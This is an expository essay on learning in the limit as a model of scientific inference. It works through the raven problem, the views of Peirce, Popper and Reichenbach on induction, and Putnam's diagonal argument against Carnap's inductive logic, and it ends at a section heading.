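# Learning in the limit as a model of scientific inference

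## What it means to learn a hypothesis in the limit

Learning in the limit is a standard for judging rules that draw general conclusions from accumulating observations. A rule meets the standard if, however the observations turn out, it eventually reaches the true answer to the question under study and keeps that answer from then on. There is no deadline for reaching the answer, and nothing has to signal that the rule has reached it. The standard is part of formal learning theory, which both philosophers and computer scientists study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains that the theory deals with how an agent should use observations to reach correct beliefs. In psychology, "learning theory" refers instead to the empirical study of how people and animals learn.

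Many philosophers of science look for something like a logical argument from evidence to theory, one that shows the theory to be probable, confirmed or reasonable to accept. According to Schulte (2005), in *Logically Reliable Inductive Inference*, learning theorists instead require a method of inquiry to reach the truth, as deduction does from true premises, but they do not require inquiry to end in certainty.

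### The raven problem

An ornithologist wants to know whether all ravens are black and examines ravens one after another. This small example contains every part of the model.

A *data stream* is an endless sequence of observations, here entries reading "black" or "nonblack". At any time the ornithologist has seen only a finite beginning of it. Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, points out that a stream represents what the inquirer would observe if the inquiry went on indefinitely, so the definition doesn't require anyone to observe forever. Exactly one stream contains only black ravens, and every other stream contains at least one nonblack raven.

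Two hypotheses compete: "all ravens are black" and "not all ravens are black".

The *background assumptions* are what the inquirer takes for granted, and they determine which data streams count as possible. The ornithologist assumes that if there are any nonblack ravens, one will eventually turn up. Lin (2022), in *Modes of Convergence to the Truth*, shows why this matters by imagining a demon who always hides a white raven behind the inquirer's back. The inquirer only ever sees black ravens, just as in a world where all ravens are black, but the true answers in the two worlds differ. A method's outputs depend only on the observations, so they are the same in both worlds, and a method that settles on the truth in one must fail in the other. Lin calls the problem without the assumption the hard raven problem and the problem with it the easy raven problem, which is the standard example in learning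 theory.

Given the assumption, the data stream alone determines which hypothesis is true, so learning theorists can treat a hypothesis as the set of data streams on which it is correct. "All ravens are black" becomes a set with a single member, and its rival contains all the other streams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead reaches the same mathematics by restricting the hypotheses to observed ravens, so that a hidden white one no longer matters. Lin objects that this presupposes a stringent view of what scientists should care about, and that this view needs a defence. The objection seems fair. The ornithologist must either assume something that no number of black ravens could establish or settle for a smaller question than the one she began with.

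A *method* is a rule that takes the observations so far and returns a hypothesis, a prediction or no opinion. Schulte stresses that this definition requires little. The inquirer may firmly believe the hypothesis or accept it provisionally, and may have arrived at it in any way.

We can compare two methods for the ravens. The generalizing method returns "all ravens are black" while every observed raven has been black, and "not all ravens are black" from the first nonblack raven onwards. The sceptical method never goes beyond what the observations entail, so it returns no opinion while every observed raven has been black, and "not all ravens are black" once a nonblack one has appeared. The table shows what both methods return on the all-black stream and on a stream whose first nonblack raven is the seventh, a white one.

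| Data stream | Method | After observations 1 to 6 | From observation 7 on | Permanently right from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All black | Generalizing | "All black" | "All black" | Observation 1 |
| All black | Sceptical | No opinion | No opinion | Never |
| White seventh | Generalizing | "All black" | "Not all black" | Observation 7 |
| White seventh | Sceptical | No opinion | "Not all black" | Observation 7 |

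The generalizing method succeeds on every possible stream. If the first nonblack raven is raven *k*, the method is right from observation *k* on, and if every raven is black, it is right from the start. The sceptical method fails only on the all-black stream, where it returns no opinion forever.

### Convergence with and without a deadline

A method *converges in the limit* if it does on every possible stream what the generalizing method does on these two:

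- **Convergence in the limit:** for every possible data stream, there is a time from which the method always gives the true answer.
- **Uniform convergence:** there is a time from which, for every possible data stream, the method always gives the true answer.

The two definitions use the same phrases and differ only in the order of "for every possible data stream" and "there is a time". In a hotel, every door has a key that opens it, and it does not follow that there is one key that opens every door. In symbols, write ε for a data stream, ε|m for its first m observations, H(ε) for the hypothesis correct on ε, and M for the method. Convergence in the limit is then

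∀ε ∃n ∀m ≥ n: M(ε|m) = H(ε),

and uniform convergence is

∃n ∀ε ∀m ≥ n: M(ε|m) = H(ε),

where ε ranges over the streams that the background assumptions allow. Under uniform convergence one fixed amount of data is enough whatever the world is like. Under convergence in the limit the amount may vary from stream to stream, and there need be no upper bound on it.

Convergence in the limit is also called *identification in the limit*. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (2025), a study of rules for revising beliefs, uses it as the central criterion of successful learning and requires success on every data stream that is "sound and complete", meaning that the stream reports nothing false and eventually includes every observation that is true of the actual state. Completeness plays the same role as the assumption about visible ravens does here.

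No method converges uniformly in the raven problem. Suppose some method did, so that *n* observations were always enough. Compare the all-black stream with a stream that has *n* black ravens followed by a white one. After *n* observations, the method has received the same data from both, so it returns the same output, which is wrong on at least one of them.

A stronger assumption would change the result. If the ornithologist knew that any nonblack raven would appear among the first hundred, she could wait for the hundredth raven and then answer, and this method would converge uniformly. So the question and its background assumptions together determine which guarantees are possible. Lin (2022) infers from this that we should find out which guarantees a problem allows and require a method to meet the best of them. This rule is a good reason not to fault a method for failing to converge uniformly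 when no method could, but a weaker reason to value convergence in the limit, since a method can give any answers at all for the first million ravens and still converge.

Both definitions require a method to succeed "for every possible data stream", so a method that is right only by luck does not qualify. Consider the rule that returns "all ravens are black" whatever the data. If all ravens are in fact black, the rule is right from the first observation and never changes its answer. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, call the learning of a single target trivial because some constant rule always succeeds. It is harder for one method to succeed on every target in a class.

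### Having the truth without knowing it

On the all-black stream, the generalizing method has converged by observation 1. The ornithologist cannot know this, even after a million observations, because the ravens seen so far also fit streams on which the next one is white. She can prove before seeing any ravens that the method will settle on the truth, but if all ravens are black, she can never prove that it has already done so. On the white-seventh stream, the seventh raven shows her that not all ravens are black, and she knows the question is settled. The uncertainty therefore applies only to the answer "all ravens are black", which is the answer a generalizing scientist is usually after.

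William James made this point in *The Will to Believe* (reproduced in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*, a set of readings in metaphysics), writing that "no bell in us tolls to let us know for certain" that we have hold of the truth. James also treated "believe truth" and "shun error" as separate commandments, and a person may have to choose between them. The sceptical method follows only the commandment to shun error. It never asserts a falsehood on any stream, while the generalizing method is wrong six times in a row on the white-seventh stream. The generalizing method still ranks higher by the standard of convergence in the limit, and someone who thinks a false belief is worse than none will want an argument for that ranking. James might have wanted one too, since he held that it is wise to suspend judgment on most scientific questions, where little depends on deciding early.

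As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the objection to the sceptical method is only that, if all ravens are black, a person who follows the method never answers the question she set out to answer. The objection is not that the sceptic is irrational or overlooks the uniformity of nature, and everyone accepts that the next raven could be white however many black ones have been seen.

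### Refuting, verifying and changing one's mind

A hypothesis is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, finitely many observations eventually contradict it. It is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, finitely many observations, together with the background assumptions, eventually entail it. "All ravens are black" is refutable, since a nonblack raven eventually appears in any stream where the hypothesis is false. It is not verifiable, since no finite run of black ravens entails it. "Not all ravens are black" is verifiable but not refutable, because a hypothesis is verifiable exactly when its negation is refutable. Some hypotheses, such as "the first raven is black", are both.

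Both properties depend on the background assumptions. If any nonblack raven must appear among the first hundred, then a hundred black ravens verify that all are black. In the hard raven problem, "all ravens are black" is not even refutable, because the demon's white raven makes it false but never comes into view.

"Whenever" also makes refutability more demanding than it may seem. A white first raven would contradict the hypothesis that the first raven is black and some later raven is not. But the hypothesis is also false if all ravens are black, and no finite number of black ravens contradicts it, so it is not refutable in the sense used here.

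A *mind change* is a step at which a method drops one hypothesis for another. Moving from no opinion to a hypothesis does not count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions* adopts this convention so that a method may wait for more data before committing to a hypothesis, but its formal definition does count a retreat from a hypothesis to no opinion. The generalizing method makes no mind change on the all-black stream and one on the white-seventh stream. The sceptical method makes none on either, so a low count is not a merit by itself, and counting mind changes is most useful for comparing methods that converge. *Topological Semantics for Common Inductive Knowledge* (2026) uses the idea to assign each agent a "switching tolerance", the number of times the agent is willing to change its mind while deciding a proposition in the limit.

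*Learning by enumeration* means listing the hypotheses in a fixed order and always conjecturing the first one that the data have not yet contradicted. The generalizing method does this with "all ravens are black" first and "not all ravens are black" second. If the order is reversed, the method fails on the all-black stream, because black ravens never contradict "not all ravens are black" and the method therefore conjectures it forever.

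One can fix this by splitting the problematic hypothesis into refutable ones: "the first nonblack raven is raven 1", "the first nonblack raven is raven 2", and so on. "All ravens are black" is also refutable, so any ordering that gives every hypothesis, including this one, a finite position will work. Only finitely many hypotheses come before the true one, and all of them are false, so the data eventually contradict each of them. Once all of them have been contradicted, the method always returns the true hypothesis, because no data will ever contradict it.

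The order of the list still affects which hypotheses the method returns before it reaches the correct one. Suppose the list begins with "the first nonblack raven is raven 1", then "raven 2", then "all ravens are black", and continues with the remaining pieces. On the white-seventh stream, the method returns "raven 2" after one observation, "all ravens are black" after observations 2 to 6, and "raven 7" from then on. This is two mind changes, compared with one for the generalizing method.

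Nothing so far requires a method to be *computable*, meaning that a computer program could carry it out given unlimited time and memory. Schulte connects this requirement with the traditional picture of scientific method as a step-by-step procedure, and with Church's thesis that a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any such procedure. Both raven methods are computable, since a program need only search the record for a nonblack raven. Learning by enumeration can be harder, because the program must test whether the data contradict a given hypothesis, and for complicated hypotheses it may be unable to tell at once. Lange and colleagues assume computability from the start by describing the learner as an algorithmic device. The textbook chapter *Identification by Computable Scientists* gives two reasons for concentrating on computable learners. One is that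 people want to build artificial systems that carry out empirical inquiry. The other is the popular hypothesis in cognitive science that a computer could simulate human reasoning, which would make children's learning methods computable too.

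## Peirce, Popper and Reichenbach on induction, 1878 to 1959

An ornithologist who concludes from the ravens she has seen that all ravens are black is making an inductive inference. The lecture notes *Hume, Popper, Putnam* (2005) give a similar example: many randomly chosen samples of salt have dissolved in water, so salt is soluble. In 1739 David Hume asked what could justify inferences like these. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* presents the problem, an argument for induction must be either deductive or inductive. A deductive argument is too weak, because everything we know concerns the past and present, and no conclusion about the future follows validly from that alone. An inductive argument, such as "Induction has worked so far, so it will go on working", is circular because it relies on the principle it is meant to support.

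Charles Sanders Peirce, Karl Popper and Hans Reichenbach all gave up trying to prove that inductive predictions, such as that the next raven will be black, are true. Peirce and Reichenbach defended induction as a method without guaranteeing any particular conclusion, while Popper argued that science can do without induction.

### Peirce and the tides

According to Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, Hume's charge of circularity had almost disappeared from philosophical discussion in the nineteenth century. In 1878 the American logician Peirce instead criticized a rule taught in treatises on probability. Under this rule, someone who has seen the tide rise *m* times in a row should give another rise the probability (*m* + 1)/(*m* + 2), which is 11/12 after ten tides. Peirce pointed out that the formula gives 1/2 when *m* is 0, so a person who has never seen a tide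 and knows nothing about tides should consider one as likely as not. He thought it absurd to get a number out of ignorance. He added that if we treat every possible sequence of events as equally likely, we can learn nothing about the next tide from past ones, just as we can learn nothing about the next toss of a fair coin from a run of heads. He concluded that we can know how trustworthy an inductive procedure is, but not how probable its conclusion is in a given case.

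Peirce returned to the tides around 1901, imagining a Greek who has never heard of them. The Greek arrives at the Bay of Biscay, sees the tide rise a few times, and wonders whether it will rise every half-day forever. He tests the idea by watching further tides, finds that it holds, and provisionally accepts it. Peirce justifies this by arguing that the Greek's method must correct a wrong result if he persists in it. If the tide ever skips a half-day, he will discover this as long as he keeps watching.

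Lin notes that the Greek's problem is equivalent to the raven problem. A missed tide corresponds to a nonblack raven, and continued watching would eventually reveal any missed tide, so the proof that the generalizing method converges also applies to the Greek. This proof is deductive, and it avoids Hume's dilemma because it doesn't conclude that the tide will rise tomorrow.

Peirce accepted that the Greek's justification is the same after a dozen trials as after one, or even none, because the method is guaranteed before any data come in. The guarantee therefore gives a scientist no reason to trust a well-tested hypothesis more than an untested one. Peirce called this kind of inference the weakest of inductive arguments, and in *A Neglected Argument* (1908) he named it "crude induction". His example there was the opinion that no stones fall from the sky, which scientists abandoned all at once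 towards the end of the eighteenth century.

Peirce had a higher opinion of inductions that estimate a proportion. In *Lowell Lecture VII* (1903) he imagined drawing beans from a bag and inferring that about a tenth of all the beans are of a certain kind. If the estimate is wrong, further draws will correct it. The correction comes gradually, so the inquirer gets some warning. Peirce also remarked that some number of trials will bring the estimate within a given distance of the truth, but nobody can say in advance how many. This is close to the distinction between uniform convergence and convergence in the limit.

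But a person makes only finitely many inferences and may die before the correction arrives. Peirce had illustrated this difficulty in 1878 with a man who must draw one card, where a red card brings him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. He can draw from a pack with twenty-five red cards and one black, or from a pack with the colours reversed. He would be foolish not to choose the mostly red pack, but because he will draw only once, he can't justify his choice by how often such choices succeed in the long run. Peirce answered that logic requires us to care about an unlimited community of reasoners, whose inferences taken together do have a long run. This explains who could benefit from eventual convergence, but not very well why the man, who may care only about his own fate, should choose the mostly red pack.

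Peirce wrote in 1878 that by "the truth" we mean the opinion on which all who investigate are fated to agree, and readers often take him to define truth as whatever inquiry ends in. He encouraged this reading by also writing that year that the long-run success of induction follows from this account of reality. On this reading, inquiry reaches the truth by definition, and Lin observes that Peirce's appeal to convergence becomes trivial. Lin thinks, however, that Peirce was a realist about truth. One can reject the definition and still accept Peirce's argument about the tides, because whether the tide skips a half-day depends on the sea, and the Greek would notice the gap whatever "true" means.

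A more serious limitation is that correcting an error does not always lead to the truth. The Greek finds the true answer by discarding the false one because he has only two to choose from, but a physicist who discards a false theory of gases still has countless others to consider. Peirce held that induction only tests hypotheses and that new ones come from guessing, which he called abduction. He said that we must simply hope to guess the true explanation in a finite number of attempts. Learning by enumeration replaces this hope with a proof that the learner will reach the true hypothesis, provided that it is on the list and the data eventually contradict every false hypothesis ahead of it.

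### Popper's conjectures and refutations

Popper published *Logik der Forschung* in Vienna in the mid-1930s, and the English version, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, appeared in 1959. He restated Hume's problem as an infinite regress. A principle that justifies inductive inferences is not a truth of logic, so we would have to learn it from experience. That would require a second principle to justify inferring the first, a third to justify inferring the second, and so on without end. Norton explains that Popper preferred the regress to a circular version of the problem because he worried that critics might dismiss a circle as a mere paradox of self-reference, like "This sentence is false".

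Popper's response to the problem of induction started from an asymmetry, which is that universal laws are refutable but not verifiable, in the terms used for the ravens. However many conducting pieces of metal we examine, the law "all metals conduct electricity" doesn't follow, because the next piece might not conduct. But a single piece that fails to conduct shows that the law is false. In general, if a theory entails a prediction and the prediction fails, it follows deductively that the theory is false, whereas if the prediction succeeds, nothing follows about whether the theory is true.

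On Popper's account, scientists therefore propose bold theories, meaning ones with many observable consequences, and try to refute them. They look especially for predictions on which a new theory disagrees with existing ones. If a prediction fails, they reject the theory and look for a better one. Popper called a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated".

He also made falsifiability the mark of science, meaning that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. In *Science as Falsification*, Popper points out that astrology has an enormous mass of evidence from horoscopes and biographies but still falls short of scientific standards, so reliance on observation can't be what makes a theory scientific. As a young man he was interested in Einstein's relativity, Marx's theory of history and the psychologies of Freud and Alfred Adler. Einstein had predicted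 that the sun would bend passing starlight by a definite amount, and the eclipse expeditions of 1919 could have contradicted this prediction. Popper thought the psychologists, by contrast, could interpret any human behaviour as support for their theories.

Reichenbach objected in 1935 that refutation is not purely deductive either. The step from a failed prediction to the falsity of the theory is deductive, but scientists must first accept that the prediction failed, and experimental results are only probable. Norton gives the example of the physicist Dayton Miller, who in 1925 reported an experiment that contradicted special relativity. Einstein agreed that the theory could not survive if the result was correct, but offered to bet that it wasn't. Popper acknowledged that scientists have to decide which observation reports to accept, and that logic doesn't determine that decision. The model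 of learning in the limit avoids the difficulty by assuming that the observations in a data stream are correct, so its results about refutation apply to an idealized case.

Popper claimed very little about where this process leads. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he wrote that a successful test "can only temporarily support the theory", and he denied that successful predictions could establish theories as true "or even as merely 'probable'". Corroboration is a record of past tests and gives no assurance that the theory, or the method that selected it, will do well in the future.

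Popper thought that theories are true or false and that scientists are looking for true ones. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963) he defended the idea that a theory is true if it corresponds to the facts, and he allowed that scientists might find a true theory without being able to know that they had. He also tried to define what makes one false theory nearer to the truth than another. Roughly, theory B is nearer than theory A if B adds true consequences without adding false ones, or drops false ones without dropping true ones.

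In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. Suppose that B has a true consequence *t* which A lacks. Since B is false, it also has a false consequence *f*. Then "*t* and *f*" is a false consequence of B, and A lacks it, because a theory that entailed it would entail *t*. So B cannot gain a truth without also gaining a falsehood, and a similar argument shows that it cannot lose a falsehood without losing a truth. Under Popper's definition, therefore, a series of refuted theories cannot approach the truth.

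The generalizing method for the ravens keeps a universal hypothesis until an observation refutes it, much as Popper recommended. The proof that this method converges uses no induction, so Popper could have accepted it, and claimed more than he did, while still rejecting induction. But he offered no theorem of this kind, and whether conjecture and refutation converges depends on the question under investigation.

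### Putnam's objection and Popper's reply

People also use theories to decide what to do. Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, discusses a bet on how a helium balloon will move in the cabin of an accelerating aeroplane. Someone who has to bet needs a prediction now, and knowing that a theory has passed its tests so far isn't enough.

Hilary Putnam had made this a general objection to Popper in "The 'Corroboration' of Theories", a 1974 essay in the Library of Living Philosophers' *Karl Popper*. Putnam argued that when scientists accept a law, they are recommending that others rely on it, often for practical purposes. Popper treated practical applications as more tests of the theory, and Putnam thought that this cut science off from its origins in people's efforts to change and control the world. Scientists have grounds for recommending a theory only if passing severe tests gives us a reason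 to expect that it will keep working, and that expectation is an inductive inference from past success to future success.

Popper answered his critics in the same volume. He held that it is rational to act on the best-tested theory, because that theory has best survived critical discussion and nothing is more rational than critical discussion. But he denied that we have good reasons to expect such a choice to succeed, and said Hume had shown that we have none.

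The reply is consistent, but it doesn't help much with the bet. Every test so far agrees with both "all metals conduct electricity" and "all metals conduct electricity until the end of this year, and none do afterwards". An electrician planning next year's work needs a reason to expect the first hypothesis to succeed and the second to fail, and Popper says there is none. Frederick (2020), who is sympathetic to Popper, argues in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* that Popper solved the problem of induction but not this practical problem. Norton's example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which predicts further warming so that governments will act on the prediction. He doubts that the panel would persuade many governments if all it could say for the underlying theory was that nobody had refuted it yet.

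I think Putnam is right about how people use science, and his objection also applies to Peirce. The Greek can prove that his method will eventually correct any mistake about the tides, but this proof gives him no reason to expect a tide tomorrow morning. Popper's account offers no guarantee of eventual convergence, but nobody can work out from such a guarantee alone how far to trust the current theory.

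### Reichenbach's straight rule

Reichenbach agreed with Hume that nobody can prove induction reliable, but he thought science would become arbitrary without it. He set out his solution in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) and again in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). It concerns a sequence of events, some of which have a certain outcome. Let *fₙ* be the proportion of the first *n* events that have the outcome. The *limiting frequency* is the number *p*, if there is one, that these proportions approach as *n* increases. Under the rule now known as the *straight rule*, the inquirer estimates the limiting frequency after *n* events to be the observed frequency *fₙ*.

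Suppose the outcome occurs on every third event, so the sequence repeats "no, no, yes". The limiting frequency is 1/3, and from the 66th event on the estimate is within 0.01 of it. Suppose a second sequence is identical for the first 900 events and then is "yes" forever. Its limiting frequency is 1, because the 600 early failures matter less and less as the sequence grows.

| Events observed | Estimate for "no, no, yes" throughout | Estimate for "yes" forever after event 900 |
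|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1,800 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 6,000 | 0.333 | 0.900 |
| 60,000 | 0.333 | 0.990 |
| Limiting frequency | 1/3 | 1 |

After 900 events the inquirer has the same data in both cases and makes the same estimate, which is badly wrong in one of them. In that case the estimate doesn't come within 0.01 of the truth until event 60,000. We could make the delay as long as we like by moving the change later in the sequence.

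Reichenbach's argument for using the rule, usually called his vindication of induction, has four steps:

1. The inquirer's aim is to find the limiting frequency *p*. To say that *p* exists means that for every margin δ > 0, however small, there is some *N* such that |*fₙ* − *p*| < δ for all *n* ≥ *N*.
2. If the sequence has no limiting frequency, no method can find one.
3. If *p* exists, then by definition the observed frequencies eventually stay within any chosen margin of *p*. The estimates of the straight rule are the observed frequencies, so they do the same.
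4. Therefore, if any method can find the limiting frequency, the straight rule will find it.

The argument does not depend on nature being uniform, or even on a limiting frequency existing. Some sequences have no limiting frequency, such as one "yes", then two "no", four "yes", eight "no" and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The observed frequency of "yes" in this sequence keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Reichenbach claims only that the inquirer loses nothing by trying the straight rule, not that it works in such a case.

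Reichenbach compared the inquirer to a man who wants to fish in unknown waters. The man can't tell whether there are any fish, but he should cast his net, since otherwise he will certainly catch nothing. Norton replies that the man may lose time he could have spent finding food elsewhere. He adds that scientists use induction because they trust it, not because they have run out of alternatives. The first reply is a fair objection to the advice to cast the net, since the advice is only good if the man doesn't give up too much by following it. Neither reply affects the mathematical claim in the third step, which is true regardless of why anyone uses the rule.

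However, the argument covers much less than all of science, and doesn't even cover the raven problem. If the seventh raven is white and all the others are black, the limiting frequency of black ravens is 1, just as it is if every raven is black. An inquirer therefore can't use the straight rule to find out whether a law has exceptions.

The straight rule also doesn't give the best predictions of single events. If events repeat the pattern "no, no, yes", someone who notices this can predict every one correctly, while the rule gives only the overall frequency of 1/3. Reichenbach discussed a similar case involving a clairvoyant and answered that we could use induction to check the clairvoyant's record. This is a sensible way to assess predictions, but not to come up with them. So Reichenbach went too far in 1949 when he claimed that the rule will lead us to statements about the future if anyone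 can make such statements at all. He had proved this only for statements about limiting frequencies.

Even a limiting frequency depends on the order of the events. If "no, no, yes" repeats forever, the limiting frequency of "yes" is 1/3. Because each outcome occurs infinitely often, the same events can be rearranged to alternate, which changes the limiting frequency to 1/2. The rule's estimates also approach the true value but don't necessarily settle on it. In the original sequence the estimate is exactly 1/3 only after every third event, so the rule converges in the limit, in the sense defined for the ravens, only if the inquirer accepts an answer that is correct to within a fixed margin. Salmon complained that other rules approach the same limits, and Carnap objected that a guarantee about the long run gives the inquirer no guidance in the short run.

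Peirce and Reichenbach each found a kind of question for which they could guarantee eventual success, but neither worked out which questions in general allow such a guarantee. Reichenbach's argument, for example, raises the question of whether a sequence has a limiting frequency at all. The straight rule doesn't answer this question, because it returns an estimate either way, and Reichenbach neither gave another method that would answer it nor proved that none exists. Such a proof requires a definition of "method" general enough to include methods nobody has thought of.

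## Putnam's argument against Carnap's inductive logic, 1963

In 1963 Hilary Putnam proved that every method a computer could use to predict the next observation from the previous ones fails to learn some pattern that a computer could generate. He aimed the proof at Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher who had been working on a logic of induction since 1942.

### What Carnap wanted from a confirmation function

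Carnap accepted Hume's conclusion that nobody can show that inductive reasoning must succeed, but he thought philosophers could still work out how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. In *On Inductive Logic*, he treated this "degree of confirmation" as a logical relation between two sentences. In deductive logic, evidence *e* either entails a hypothesis *h* or does not, whereas a *confirmation function* c assigns the pair a number c(*h*, *e*) between 0 and 1, which is the probability of *h* given *e*. Carnap wanted this number to depend only on the rules of the language in which scientists state *h* and *e*, so that anyone could check it by calculation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he also meant it to serve as a fair betting rate and a guide to practical decisions.

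Infinitely many functions obey the laws of probability, so Carnap looked for further requirements. One was *symmetry*, which requires a confirmation function to treat all individuals alike. Someone who knows only that ravens *a* and *b* are black should be exactly as confident that raven *c* is black as that raven *d* is.

Glennan (1994), in *Why There Can't be a Logic of Induction*, discusses Carnap's example of drawing four balls from an urn, each of them white or black. The draws have sixteen possible sequences. If we give each sequence a probability of 1/16, the second ball has a probability of 1/2 of being white whatever the colour of the first, and we learn nothing from the draws. Peirce had made the same complaint about treating all sequences of tides as equally likely. Carnap preferred a function he called c\*. It gives a probability of 1/5 to each possible number of white balls,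 from none to four, and divides each fifth equally among the sequences with that number.

| White balls | Number of sequences | Probability of each, if all are equal | Probability of each under c\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Under c\* the first ball is white with probability 1/2, and the first two are both white with probability 1/5 + 1/20 + 1/20 + 1/30 = 1/3. So if the first ball is white, the second is also white with probability (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. In general, c\* gives any particular sequence of *n* draws with *k* white balls the probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!. One more white ball multiplies this by (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is therefore the probability that the next ball is white. This is Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The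 rule about tides that Peirce criticized is the special case in which every observation so far has been a success.

Glennan objects that four tosses of a coin have the same formal structure as four draws from an urn, yet after one head most of us would still give a second head a probability of 1/2. He concludes that we choose an inductive rule using background beliefs about what produces the data. Carnap could answer that our evidence about coins belongs in the evidence statement *e*, and Glennan grants that this reply has some merit. Putnam's objection is harder to answer this way, because it applies whichever confirmation function Carnap chooses.

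Carnap's functions also have trouble with universal laws. Under c\*, the first *n* balls are all white with probability 1/(*n* + 1), which shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows. If the draws never end, the law that every ball is white has probability 0, and no finite number of white balls can raise that probability. Carnap responded by measuring a law's support by the probability that its next instance will agree with it, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* white balls. Putnam used the same measure, so his argument doesn't require a confirmation function to make any law probable.

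### Laplace's rule on an alternating stream

Each observation is a bit, 1 for a white ball and 0 for a black one. The table shows what Laplace's rule predicts when the data stream is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on forever.

| Observed so far | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Actual next bit | Probability the rule gave to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
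| 1, 0, 1 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 |

After an even number of bits, half of them are 1s and the rule gives each value a probability of 1/2. After an odd number there is one extra 1, so the rule slightly favours another 1, but the next bit is 0. Even after a million observations, the rule never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, although most people would notice the pattern within ten.

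Other symmetric functions have the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a function is symmetric and gives every finite sequence a positive probability, then observing a 1 can never make the next bit less likely to be 1. Suppose such a function gives one of the 1s in the alternating stream a probability above 1/2. After that 1 arrives, the probability of another 1 is still above 1/2, so the 0 that follows has a probability below 1/2. The function therefore cannot predict both a 1 and the 0 after it.

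The obvious repair is to make the function take account of order. For example, we could apply Laplace's rule separately to the bits that follow a 0 and the bits that follow a 1. In the alternating stream, each bit differs from the one before it, so from the fourth bit on the repaired rule gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. Putnam's argument shows that no repair of this kind can produce a computable rule that learns every computable pattern.

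### Putnam's two conditions

Putnam had earlier tried to help Carnap's project. *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages* (Putnam 1956) took up the complaint that Carnap had defined degree of confirmation only for languages much simpler than the language of science. In 1963 Putnam argued that no adequate definition was possible. He made the argument in an essay for the Library of Living Philosophers' *Rudolf Carnap*, which also contains Carnap's replies, and in "Probability and Confirmation", a talk for Voice of America.

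A *computable hypothesis*, in Putnam's argument, specifies every bit of the data stream, and a computer program can work out each of these bits. "The bits alternate, starting with 1" is one example, and "a bit is 1 exactly when its position is a prime number" is another. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, sets out two conditions that Putnam placed on a confirmation function:

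- (I) If a computable hypothesis is true, then after enough observations the probability that the next bit agrees with it rises above 1/2 and stays there.
- (II) For any computable hypothesis and any point in the data, one can compute a number *m* such that, if the next *m* bits agree with the hypothesis, the function gives the bit after them a probability above 1/2 of agreeing too.

Condition (I) applies the idea of convergence in the limit to extrapolation. It sets no deadline and doesn't require the probability to approach 1. Putnam defended it by claiming that scientists' actual methods would eventually discover any computable pattern, so an adequate reconstruction of those methods must be able to as well.

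Condition (II) is a weak requirement of computability. A function that meets condition (I) also meets condition (II) if a computer can calculate its probabilities. A program can try *m* = 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a probability above 1/2, and condition (I) guarantees that the search will end. Condition (II) doesn't require uniform convergence, because *m* may depend on the hypothesis and on the data so far, and the probability may fall again later.

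### The diagonal argument

The simplest version of the proof, which later authors often use, assumes that a computer can calculate the function's probabilities exactly. We then use the function to construct a data stream on which it fails:

1. Calculate the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. If this probability is above 1/2, make the next bit 0. Otherwise, make it 1.
3. Add the new bit to the data and return to step 1.

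If the function gives 1 a probability above 1/2, the next bit is 0, which has a probability below 1/2. If the function gives 1 a probability of 1/2 or less, the next bit is 1. Either way, the bit that arrives had a probability of at most 1/2. The stream is computable because the three steps are a program for generating it. So there is a true computable hypothesis whose next instance never gets a probability above 1/2, and the function violates condition (I). The proof assumes only that the confirmation function is computable, so it applies to every computable confirmation function.

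The three steps produce the alternating stream when applied to Laplace's rule. The rule starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 1. It then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second bit is 0, which brings the rule back to 1/2. The same steps applied to the repaired rule, which looks at the previous bit, produce 1, 1, 0, followed by 1, 1, 0, 0 repeated forever. A rule that looks at the previous two bits can learn this stream, but the steps produce a new stream on which that rule fails.

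Step 2 can be a problem for a program that only approximates the probabilities, because if the true value is exactly 1/2, closer and closer approximations may never show whether it is above 1/2. Putnam's own version avoids this by using condition (II). We start with the hypothesis that every bit is 0. By condition (II), we can compute a number of 0s after which the function gives another 0 a probability above 1/2. We write down that many 0s, followed by a 1. We then take the hypothesis that all the remaining bits are 0, compute how many more 0s would again bring the probability above 1/2, and write those down, followed by another 1. Repeating this gives a computable stream of 0s interrupted by infinitely many 1s. Each 1 comes when the function gives a 0 a probability above 1/2, so the probability of the correct next bit never stays above 1/2. Therefore, no function can meet both conditions.

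The proof shows that every computable function fails on some computable stream. That stream depends on the function, and another function may learn it easily. For any computable stream, some computable function succeeds, if only because we can build the right answer into the function.

### The "cleverest possible" learning machine

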